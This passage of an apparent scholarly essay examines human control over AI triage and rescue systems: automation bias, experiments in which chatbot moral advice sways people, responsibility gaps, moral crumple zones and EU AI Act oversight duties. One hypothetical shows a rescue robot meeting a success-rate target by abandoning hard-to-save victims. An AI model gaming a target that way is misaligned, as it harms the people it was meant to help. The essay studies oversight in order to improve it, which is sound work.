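The scoring is probably also at fault. For a participant who favoured married people, a married patient counted +1 in intensive care, 0 on the ward and −1 at home, regardless of how ill the patient was. A married man with mild symptoms who went home therefore counted against the participant's values, although he didn't need a bed. Symptoms contribute up to 3 points to the agent's score and the four personal factors together at most 0.8, so the measure mostly reflected how ill patients were. A better measure would compare equally ill patients, like the librarian and the nurse, and check which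 one gets the bed.

### Telling control from luck

Van der Waa and colleagues would accept that people can control a team without being in the loop, as long as the team follows the guidelines and those people's values, and the people feel in control. Even together, these conditions don't show that the person causes the team's good behaviour. Under supervised autonomy, a participant who answered the questions and then left the room would get the same compliance score as one who watched every decision. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team can meet the guidelines by coincidence, but they think sustained compliance is generally good evidence of control. However, a well-built agent could comply for years under a supervisor who never pays attention.

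People can feel more or less in control than they are. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a paper on how AI affects both concepts, describes research in which people felt in control when they weren't, and didn't feel in control when they played a central part in what happened. Something similar may have happened to the professionals. They felt in control with decision support, though many changed their decision when the agent disagreed, and they felt no control with supervised autonomy, even though their answers could change who got a bed.

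Researchers can measure a person's contribution to a decision separately from how responsible she feels for it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares three shares of responsibility for someone using a decision aid: the share a model predicts, the share she actually has, and the share she feels she has. In its experiments, the actual and felt shares both rose with the predicted one. So people's impressions are somewhat informative, at least in simple tasks, but they can't replace measuring what people do.

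The tracking condition suggests a more direct test of control through instructions in triage. Researchers could keep the patients the same, have the participant change one priority, and see whether the right decisions change and the others stay the same. To test control through supervision, they would have to make the agent give bad advice or make a bad decision, and see whether the person notices in time and corrects it. Neither TNO experiment did this systematically, so their results don't show whether supervisors agreed with the agent because it was right or would have agreed with anything.

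## How machine advice affects human moral judgement

*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a Dutch thesis, describes an experiment on whether people notice and correct a machine's bias. Participants triaged patients in a simulated pandemic with an agent that gave no explanations. The agent was biased for some participants and fair for others. Participants with the biased agent did not resist its bias or make up for it in the team's results, even though the agent only supported their decisions.

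The result supports Wood's warning that people can offload their judgement onto a machine that only advises. This is a problem for the strict view, and for the middle view whenever a robot hands over a decision with a recommendation.

### How advice takes hold

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two errors it leads to. A chief makes an error of commission if she sends her crew to the room the robot recommends despite having just heard a shout from another. She makes an error of omission if she walks past a door because the robot raised no alarm. Dobos and colleagues also describe *moral buffering*, in which people defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt, because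 they can tell themselves that the machine chose if the victim dies.

People conform to a group because they fear its disapproval or because they assume that so many others must know something. Few people fear a machine's disapproval, so machines probably influence people mainly because people assume they know something. Time pressure makes any recommendation harder to resist, since checking it can take much longer than accepting it. The triage participants who did not read the agent's explanations were under this kind of pressure.

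A display can steer a choice before anyone recommends anything. Longo observes that an interface may highlight survivors' heat signatures while reducing uncertain areas to a single score. A chief who sees five victims ranked by priority can disagree with the ranking, but she can't object to the software filtering out a sixth as noise if she doesn't know he is there.

### Chatbots and trolleys

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it in different wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then ran an experiment in which they showed one of these answers to Americans who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem, where someone can either divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one or stop it by pushing a stranger off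 a bridge.

The analysis covers the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice. They found the sacrifice more acceptable if the advice favoured it, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority's view. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference. Yet 80 per cent said that they would have judged the same without advice. The judgements they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, so most of them had apparently adopted a view that ChatGPT expressed only for some wordings of the question.

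Later work supports the main finding but shows that the effect varies. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though it did not affect some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff also found that advice from AI and from people had comparable effects. In the first study, advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had hardly any effect.

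### Answers with and without reasons

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared a machine's influence with that of a group of people. They divided 165 people into four groups and gave everyone 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group was advised by six accomplices, who posed as participants on a video call and all gave the same answer. Two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave one of these groups only its answers and gave the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. The fourth group had no adviser. In 12 of the dilemmas, the advisers' answers went against common moral views.

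People followed the AI with reasons more than the AI without reasons, by 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a large effect. They also followed the human majority more than the AI without reasons, by 0.83 standard deviations. The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons was 0.22 and not statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, though, the true difference could be as large as the one between the two AIs, so the result doesn't show that the human majority and the AI with reasons were equally persuasive.

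Participants answered aloud and then privately on a form. In the group with human advisers, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3 per cent in the group whose AI adviser gave reasons. Much of the agreement with the human advisers was therefore only public, while people who agreed with the AI usually did so in private too. Venerina and colleagues think that AI reasoning may have a more lasting effect on attitudes than group pressure, but people filled in the form straight after speaking, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. In an interview, one participant admitted that the AI had given "something of a hint" but still felt that "the authorship was mine".

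Venerina and colleagues score conformity by how close people came to a set of reference answers, which they say came from the group without an adviser. Taken literally, this would count the most independent people as the most conformist, so the reference was presumably the advisers' answer. That reading fits the interviews, in which people who had heard the bare AI tended to dismiss it as soulless or undertrained. But the effect sizes need to be replicated with a clearer measure before anyone relies on them.

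### A teammate of three months

In trolley experiments, people usually get advice once, from a stranger, whereas a fire crew would know its robot. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

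The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, killing about 6 million people, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, killing about 4 million. Each cadet chose first alone, then after the assistant advised minimizing total deaths, and again after it advised minimizing civilian deaths.

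| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the cadets ended with the same position they had started with, and nearly all the others had become more protective of civilians. Some of those advised by the robot were openly sceptical ("I do not trust the morals of a computer"), but as a group they changed their positions about as much as those with a human adviser. Few cadets in either group wrote that they were simply doing as the assistant said. Most gave moral reasons, which changed with the advice. About half mentioned keeping total deaths down after the first recommendation, and far fewer did after the second.

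Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answers because they took the repeated question as a sign that they should. Reversing the order for half the cadets would have shown whether they were weighing both considerations or following whichever they heard last.

### When people ignore the machine

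Machine advice does not always affect people's decisions. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels identifying objects in the style of military image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected whether cadets decided correctly. In one set of films, cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so correct labels could have prevented many errors.

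The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. A chief looking at a robot's summary of a smoke-filled room cannot check it that way. The labels also only identified objects, without recommending or arguing for a choice. This fits the weak effect of the bare AI in the conformity experiment. Together, the two results suggest that people are most open to influence when a machine gives reasons and they cannot check the facts for themselves.

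No experiment of this kind has tested working clinicians or rescuers who choose between patients. The seven health professionals in the Dutch hospital simulation never faced deliberately bad advice. Professionals might resist such advice better than students because they have firmer views about triage, or less well because they have less time.

### Would she reject bad advice?

The robot can influence the chief without taking away her control. Suppose it tells her that a man in an armchair is unconscious, not asleep, and she decides to fetch him first. She has responded to a good reason, as guidance control requires. The same is true if the robot reminds her of something she would have considered herself with more time. But she has lost control if she would have followed the opposite advice just as readily.

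People who ask for advice don't necessarily want agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. They measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each of them. In a dilemma about promotion or family time, for example, the advisers would give someone who puts family first the following answers:

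| Adviser | Example | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same reasons | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Same decision, other reasons | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Other decision, same reasons | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your family | 40% |

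Participants saw eight such dilemmas and most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the other option, by 8 to 10 percentage points over each of the other two. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about. However, they inferred participants' decisions from a questionnaire about values rather than asking what they would do. Someone who puts family first may well favour the promotion, and would then agree with the adviser that was meant to disagree with them.

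The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks and could also refuse all of them. They refused in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38 per cent when it would act for them. These figures measure people's choice of adviser rather than its influence on their views. They still suggest a risk, because an adviser that knows a chief's values can present almost any conclusion as following from them.

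A better test of control is whether the person takes good advice and rejects bad advice. Suppose three chiefs each complete a long series of drills, choosing which victim to help before they see the robot's recommendation. For each chief, the recommendation differs from her first choice in 100 cases. She later reviews these cases with all the facts and plenty of time, and concludes that the robot was right in 60 and she was right in 40.

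| | Follows the robot when it is right | Follows the robot when it is wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chief | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 58 |
| Second chief | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 80 |
| Third chief | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |

The first chief follows nine in ten of the robot's recommendations, whether they are good or bad. The advice helps her, since she would have been right in only 40 cases on her own, but she would have been right in 60 if she had always followed it. Having her make the final decision therefore adds nothing. The second chief does better than either she or the robot would alone, and only her result gives a good reason to keep a person in the loop. The third chief would make the same decisions without the robot.

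The weak point of this test is the later review. Krügel and colleagues found that people can adopt advice as their own view, so the first chief might look back and approve of everything she did. Reviewing cases without seeing the robot's recommendation would help. A fire service could also plant errors agreed on beforehand, such as a ranking that puts the landlord first for no medical reason. Reasonable chiefs will still disagree about hard cases, but a chief who accepts that ranking is clearly not in control.

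She might also decide to follow the robot every time because she has good evidence that its record is better than hers. She could defend that as a choice to delegate. Having her approve each rescue as well would only cause delay.

### Skill without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of *moral deskilling*, in which people who hand over moral decisions lose the ability to make them. Dobos and colleagues set out the reasoning, which goes back to Aristotle's view that people learn to be good by practice. Moral judgement consists of several skills: noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, reaching a conclusion and acting on it. People who stop using these skills will gradually lose them. But they will eventually need the skills again, perhaps when a robot has broken down, because no machine will settle every case.

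There is little direct evidence on whether people lose moral skill over years of relying on machines. Longo cites work linking passive monitoring to poorer awareness of the situation and less readiness to intervene, but that concerns attention during a task, not the long-term loss of a skill. Tossell's study of cadets offers weak evidence against such a loss. After three months with the robot, the cadets' unaided choices resembled those of cadets with a human teammate, and most were compromises, as in earlier research. However, the assistants had mainly supplied intelligence during those months and had not made moral decisions for the cadets, and nobody had tested the cadets' judgement beforehand.

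The risk to operators' moral judgement probably depends on which decisions the machine takes. A system that takes over when operators are overloaded will tend to take the hard cases, from which they would learn most. A system that hands sensitive decisions to the operator takes only the easy ones, which is better for an experienced fire chief but may be worse for a beginner. Fire chiefs may so rarely have to choose between victims that they get little practice anyway. If so, regular drills could give them more practice than they have now, with or without a robot.

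### Moral injury at a distance

*Moral injury* is lasting distress over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral convictions. Research on military drone operators suggests that working remotely through machines protects people from moral injury less than one would expect if machines buffered them from guilt. Longo describes how detailed sensor data can bring operators close to the people they watch, even though the operators can do nothing for them. Operators may feel that they have failed morally even if they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If they come to doubt the criteria built into the system, they may also lose trust in the organisation that made them rely on it.

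*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of drone operators' mental health, divides crews into those who only observe and those who also carry out strikes. Observers suffer mostly from exhaustion and from helplessness at being unable to intervene. Those who strike also face guilt over killing and worry about civilian casualties, and preliminary evidence suggests they have more moral distress and burnout. Rates of diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder may not differ significantly between the two groups.

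A rescue supervisor who watches a drone choose between victims would be closer to the observers. She kills nobody, but she may see the death of someone the drone passed over. Taking the choice away from her could therefore replace guilt with helplessness. This is a guess from military evidence, and it may not hold in rescue work, where the supervisor also sees the people her team saves.

### What might help

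It is easy to ask people for their own judgement before they see any advice. Tossell's cadets answered first and half of them still changed their answers after seeing the advice, so this doesn't prevent influence. It does leave a record of what each person originally thought, and some cadets who went back to their first answer gave that as their reason. To find out whether answering first also makes people more resistant to advice, researchers would need a comparison group that sees the advice first. In triage, the extra step takes time for every patient.

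Giving reasons can make the problem worse. In the conformity experiment, the AI's reasons made it persuasive even though they supported answers that most people reject. An explanation that argues for a recommendation is part of the advice, so it can't also serve as a check on it. Showing the consequences of each option is more even-handed. In the firefighting study, it led people to step in more often but did not raise their control score. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, which is a sensible inference from cadets who shifted one way and then the other, but they have not tested it.

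Designers have sketched a decision aid for the operator of an unarmed military surveillance drone. When the drone finds something it can't classify, one screen shows the likely benefits and harms for soldiers and civilians, and the operator can widen or narrow the area and period covered. Another lists duties and rights that may apply. A third shows who runs the local hospital and who depends on it for food and water, and a fourth describes how an exemplary officer handled a similar case. The aid leaves the moral decision to people but still influences them, because an operator who sees a picture of the hospital manager may care more about the hospital than about a school shown without a picture. Nobody yet knows whether an operator could use all four screens during a mission.

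Simple warnings have a mixed record. Telling people that their adviser was a chatbot did not protect them from its influence in Krügel's experiment, and the warning in Dobos's experiment may have led cadets to ignore correct labels as well as wrong ones. People can't learn from a general warning which outputs to doubt. Longo proposes that displays show conflicting data and uncertain areas, so that the chief can look harder where the software is weakest. He presents his design proposals as working hypotheses, and this one depends on the chief having time to look.

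Drawing on Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), Longo also wants operators to be able to contest a system's inputs. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman are concerned with *defeaters*, facts that remove the grounds for trusting a conclusion. A sensor may be unreliable, the system may leave out something important, or conditions may differ from those in which developers trained it. An explanation can show operators such a mistake, but they need a way to contest the input to correct it. Doing so can change every decision that rests on that input, whereas overruling the robot changes only one. If the chief tells the robot that its camera can't see behind a hot boiler, the robot should stop treating the boiler room as empty and revise its whole order of search.

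So far, the case for contestability rests mainly on argument. Contestability would not have helped people who never noticed that their triage agent was biased, because operators can only challenge inputs they have reason to doubt. Researchers could test how much it helps by running a drill with a deliberately faulty sensor and comparing chiefs who can correct the input with chiefs who can only accept or reject the robot's choice.

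## Who is responsible when the machine chose

Suppose a rescue robot has learned from several hundred fires that people near a window usually get out by ladder. Nobody taught it this, but it now goes to other people first, which usually saves lives. At the next fire, a man is near a window, but the windows have bars. The robot passes his door twice when it has time to fetch him. He dies in the smoke, and his widow wants to know who is to blame.

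Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that learn. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Written or implicit instructions give users control of a device by telling them what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while it works has no fixed behaviour for instructions to describe. Its errors are also not always defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

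Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to try for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen. They also built the machine to make choices they could not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not control the choice either. Trying the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer, so nothing done to it would be punishment.

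Applied to the fire, the argument is:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The engineers could not have foreseen what the robot would learn about windows, and the chief could not have foreseen that it would leave this man behind.
3. The robot is not the kind of thing anyone can blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for the man's death.

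Sparrow adds the premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find another way to deal with the responsibility gap. Like the dignity argument, Sparrow's premise rests partly on respect for the people we kill, so it is weaker in the case of a fire. But Sparrow also thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, and the widow has as good a claim to know this as a soldier's family.

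The second premise is the doubtful one. Nobody foresaw this particular mistake, but the chief could foresee that the robot would sometimes pass over someone it could have saved. A gunner can't foresee where a stray shell will land, but we still hold whoever ordered the shelling responsible. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for machines that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it no longer applies once a machine really chooses for itself, and he compares such machines to child soldiers. A child assassin may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the commander does not control the child, and the child is too young to blame.

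That comparison requires the robot to have goals of its own. A robot that learned a bad shortcut while pursuing its owners' goal seems closer to the shell. Engineers know that software learns such shortcuts, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background, and they could have looked for them. The fire service could have let the robot learn only between fires and tested each new version before using it. If it was reasonable to expect these precautions, somebody was negligent and there is no responsibility gap.

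### Four things the widow may be missing

People who ask who is responsible want more than someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps that have different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | In the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the choice to another person | The chief can't tell the widow why the robot passed the door |
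| Public accountability | Officials who can explain it to a public body | The fire service can't tell the inquest, because the manufacturer keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent such harm and are able to do it | Nobody asked what the robot had learned |

Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. The city could accept the blame and pay the widow generously even if no one could tell her why the robot went past. Gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. In a large organisation, many people can each contribute a little to a disaster without any of them doing enough to deserve the blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

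A gap in public accountability often opens when an agency buys software. Officials who used to decide cases lose that discretion to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private companies and never face the public. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states where contractors could not or would not explain mistakes in the software that allocated welfare benefits.

Active responsibility matters before anyone is hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are somebody else's problem. Other people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or give in to pressure from their superiors. In the fire, an engineer assigned to find out what the robot had learned might have saved the man, while identifying a culprit afterwards would only have given his widow someone to be angry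 with.

### Agreeing to answer for the robot

Wood would tell the widow that whoever sends a robot in is responsible for what it does. Sparrow objects that this may punish an officer for something she could not control, replacing an injustice to the victim with an injustice to the officer. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to meet this objection by having someone agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office. Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for hospitals that use opaque AI, where they want the people involved to voluntarily take some responsibility even for things that are not strictly their fault.

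People can accept some parts of responsibility this way. A fire commissioner can promise to explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and have the robot corrected. But if she took every reasonable precaution, she did nothing wrong when the man died, and signing a form can't make her guilty. Consent also has to be free. A crew chief who must sign to keep her job hasn't really agreed, so the person who decides to buy the robot is a better candidate to accept responsibility.

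Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. A fire service could do the same. The engineers would answer for testing, the commissioner for buying the robot and training enough people to use it, and the chief for where she sent it. The service has to settle this division before the fire because otherwise, as Longo describes, everyone passes the blame along: data scientists say they only chose the best metrics, testers say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted by itself.

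Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. When a chief puts her lieutenant in charge of the second floor, the lieutenant takes on part of the responsibility. A robot in the same position can't, so either the chief keeps that part or another person has to accept it.

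A shared scheme also needs a fair way to review failures. Longo borrows the philosopher Maureen Sie's distinction between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who broke a norm they should have followed, and people who reasonably disagreed about what the norm should be. A chief who overruled the robot to look for a deaf man, and lost someone else, may belong in the last group. To judge whether she does, investigators need a record of what she knew at the time. Longo wants audits to record the reasons available then as well as the outcome.

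### Fewer deaths or more redress

Perhaps some responsibility gaps are worth accepting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Nobody is to blame, and we keep building bridges. Simpson and Müller would treat robots the same way if using them lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and holds failures to the lowest rate that technology allows.

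Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think this reply is circular. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for learning machines. Until they agree, "nobody was at fault" may only mean that nobody had yet worked out what the engineers should have done.

Even with good standards, preventing harm can conflict with being able to put it right. Suppose again that chiefs save 60 of every 100 people trapped in fires and a robot saves 66. Suppose also that carelessness causes 5 of the 40 deaths under the chiefs, so those families can hold someone to account, while nobody is at fault for any of the 34 deaths under the robot. A city that kept the chiefs for the sake of accountability would let six more people die. That seems perverse, because redress matters for the victims' sake and so can hardly be a reason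 for having more of them. If the chiefs and the robot saved equally many people, the possibility of redress would be a good reason to prefer the chiefs.

Some redress doesn't require a culprit. A city can compensate the widow because its robot was involved, because everyone else benefits from having the robot, or because a community should share the cost of bad luck. Matthias notes that societies already do this through taxes and insurance when an accident is nobody's fault. But this kind of compensation doesn't give the widow an admission that someone wronged her, which some families value more than the money.

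The comparison also leaves out what happens later. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. If the manufacturer stops looking for bad shortcuts because nobody will hold it responsible, the robot's advantage may shrink from six lives to two. A city could preserve the incentive to look by charging the manufacturer for every avoidable death, regardless of fault. But a company may come to treat such payments as a running cost, which is one reason to doubt that liability rules alone can close the active gap.

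### The person nearest the machine

A city might instead put a named supervisor in charge of every robot. Matthias considered this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is needed only because there is no expert nearby. Similarly, a supervisor who properly checked every choice a rescue robot made could use up the minutes the robot was supposed to save.

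An operator who can't check a machine's choice may still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and so protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water in it, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

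Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Elish objects that journalists concentrated on the pilots and wrote much less about the design of the controls, or about the manufacturer, which already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. She doesn't claim that the pilots were blameless, and she thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

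Soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. But the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the manufacturer's automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and by the time the story came out, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. A supervisor of rescue drones is more exposed to blame, because her screen seems to show her everything and a death may be on the news that evening, before anyone has investigated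 it.

Rules that require a human overseer can add to the problem. Longo cites Green's (2022) argument that such rules may encourage people to rubber-stamp the machine's output and may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. City officials who have appointed a supervisor can say they kept a human in charge, and may then feel less need to find out whether the robot was fit to use.

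According to Sterz and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Longo, an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the fire, this means roughly that the supervisor must be able to change what the robot does in time, and must know enough about the building and the robot to see when she should. She must also be calm and alert enough to act on what she knows, and must be trying to protect the people inside, not just to avoid a complaint.

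A supervisor with a stop button who cannot see the bars on the windows has the power to intervene but lacks the knowledge she needs. If she is also watching five other drones, she may lack self-control too, through no fault of her own. The fire service controls most of these conditions because it chooses the screens, the shifts and the number of drones. When one of these conditions is missing, an inquiry should usually start with the people who arranged her job.

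### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Restricting what an overseer can do may prevent accidents but also weaken her sense of responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched videos from a delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, the drone got into trouble and the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI kept all six actions available for some people and greyed out the unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

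People with a single action left felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the outcome. But they decided faster and were right more often, as one would expect when the AI had removed every wrong answer. People rejected every option in about 3 per cent of decisions with one action left and in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions in each of the other groups.

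Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt or how accurate they were, so the restrictions improved safety only when they left people with one action. It is unclear whether people also judged the AI differently, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a difference between the groups with one action and six. Ratings of the developer did not change.

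In the last round, no action available to any group could have prevented the crash. Yet when asked straight afterwards, participants who had been able to choose felt more responsible than those who hadn't. They may have been thinking of the whole task, or they may not have realised that the crash was unavoidable. Either way, feeling responsible is poor evidence that someone could have changed the outcome.

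If two options are enough to make a supervisor feel responsible, a company could exploit this by offering her the robot's choice and one absurd alternative. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible.

An AI partner can also make people feel *more* responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank team that made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which of the two had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person they were asked about.

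| Whose responsibility | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| One's own, first study | 41 | 48 |
| One's own, third study | 48 | 59 |
| One's own, fourth study | 45 | 56 |
| Another employee's, fourth study | 55 | 64 |

In the first study, people with an AI partner put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, but they kept more for themselves than people with a human partner did. In the second study, participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide than a human colleague would, which explained part of the effect. All the cases were imaginary, so the studies can't show what people would say with their own careers at risk.

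The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why their results look opposed. Faas and colleagues took away the person's choices, while Nyilasy and colleagues changed the partner and left people to guess who had decided. Both results fit the idea that people feel responsible to the extent that they think they were free to act differently. The Dutch hospital simulation fits it too, because health professionals felt less responsible when they could only watch the agent allocate beds.

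*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) found that people cheated more when they could have a machine do it for them, especially when they could give it a vague goal instead of telling it to lie. This doesn't contradict the loan studies, because someone may admit responsibility after a mistake and still find it easier to do wrong through a machine.

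In rescue, the temptation is more likely to affect a manager than a chief at the scene. Suppose a manager wants better statistics and tells the robot to maximise the share of its rescue attempts that succeed. The robot can do this by leaving the people who are hardest to save. The manager never has to order anyone to abandon them, and may never think of it that way. He is still responsible if he could have foreseen this effect of the target, and more responsible than a supervisor who is troubled by a death she could not have prevented.

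Feeling responsible still matters, because it may lead someone to examine the next case more carefully, but it doesn't determine who is responsible. Tracing is the condition that some person understands both the system and her own accountability for it. Whether it is met depends on what she is in a position to know. An inquiry should ask what each person could have known and changed, which a questionnaire about feelings can't establish.

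### What European law requires

Longo notes that the European Union's AI Act classes systems for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. The supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The user must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These duties come close to requiring causal power and epistemic access, and they put some of the burden on institutions, which partly answers Green. They do not require a person to make each decision, so supervision with a working override could be enough.

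The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. This directly addresses the accountability gaps, but the right belongs to the person the decision concerned, and if he has died, it is not obvious that his widow could use it. It is also uncertain whether every rescue robot counts as high-risk. Software that decides which fire engine goes where clearly does. A robot that chooses whom to carry out of a building may not, because it does not dispatch crews and, on a narrow reading, does not triage patients. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

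The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027. A fire service that buys a robot before then can write the same duties into its contract and require the manufacturer to disclose enough about the software for someone to explain to a bereaved family why the robot passed the victim's door.

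## How well and how fairly machines rank victims

If the manufacturer explains that the robot passed the door because its camera found no pulse, the family will want to know whether a firefighter at the same door would have done better. The case for delegation depends on the same comparison, but few studies directly compare machines and people in the same conditions.

### What accuracy can measure

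To rank victims, a machine has to detect each person's state, such as whether they are bleeding or breathing. It then has to predict who would benefit from help, and by how much, and weigh one person against another.

Detection is the easiest to score. In an exercise, the organisers know which casualty has which wound, and a chest sensor gives a volunteer's true heart rate. Researchers can score predictions by waiting to see what happens, and can check them across many patients, for example by seeing whether about 40 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40 per cent die. The benefit of a rescue is harder to measure because it is the difference between someone's chances with it and without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Hospital records list who received life-saving treatment, which only approximates who would have died without it.

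No such record exists for checking how a machine weighs victims against each other. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 triage dilemmas, an expanded version of the set that Hu and colleagues used. Without special prompting, GPT-4 matched high targets, such as high moral desert, in 85.5 per cent of cases and low ones in 14.5 per cent. It apparently picked much the same patients either way, so its accuracy depended on which target the testers set. Steering a model towards a particular medic's profile raises its score but does not show that the medic is right.

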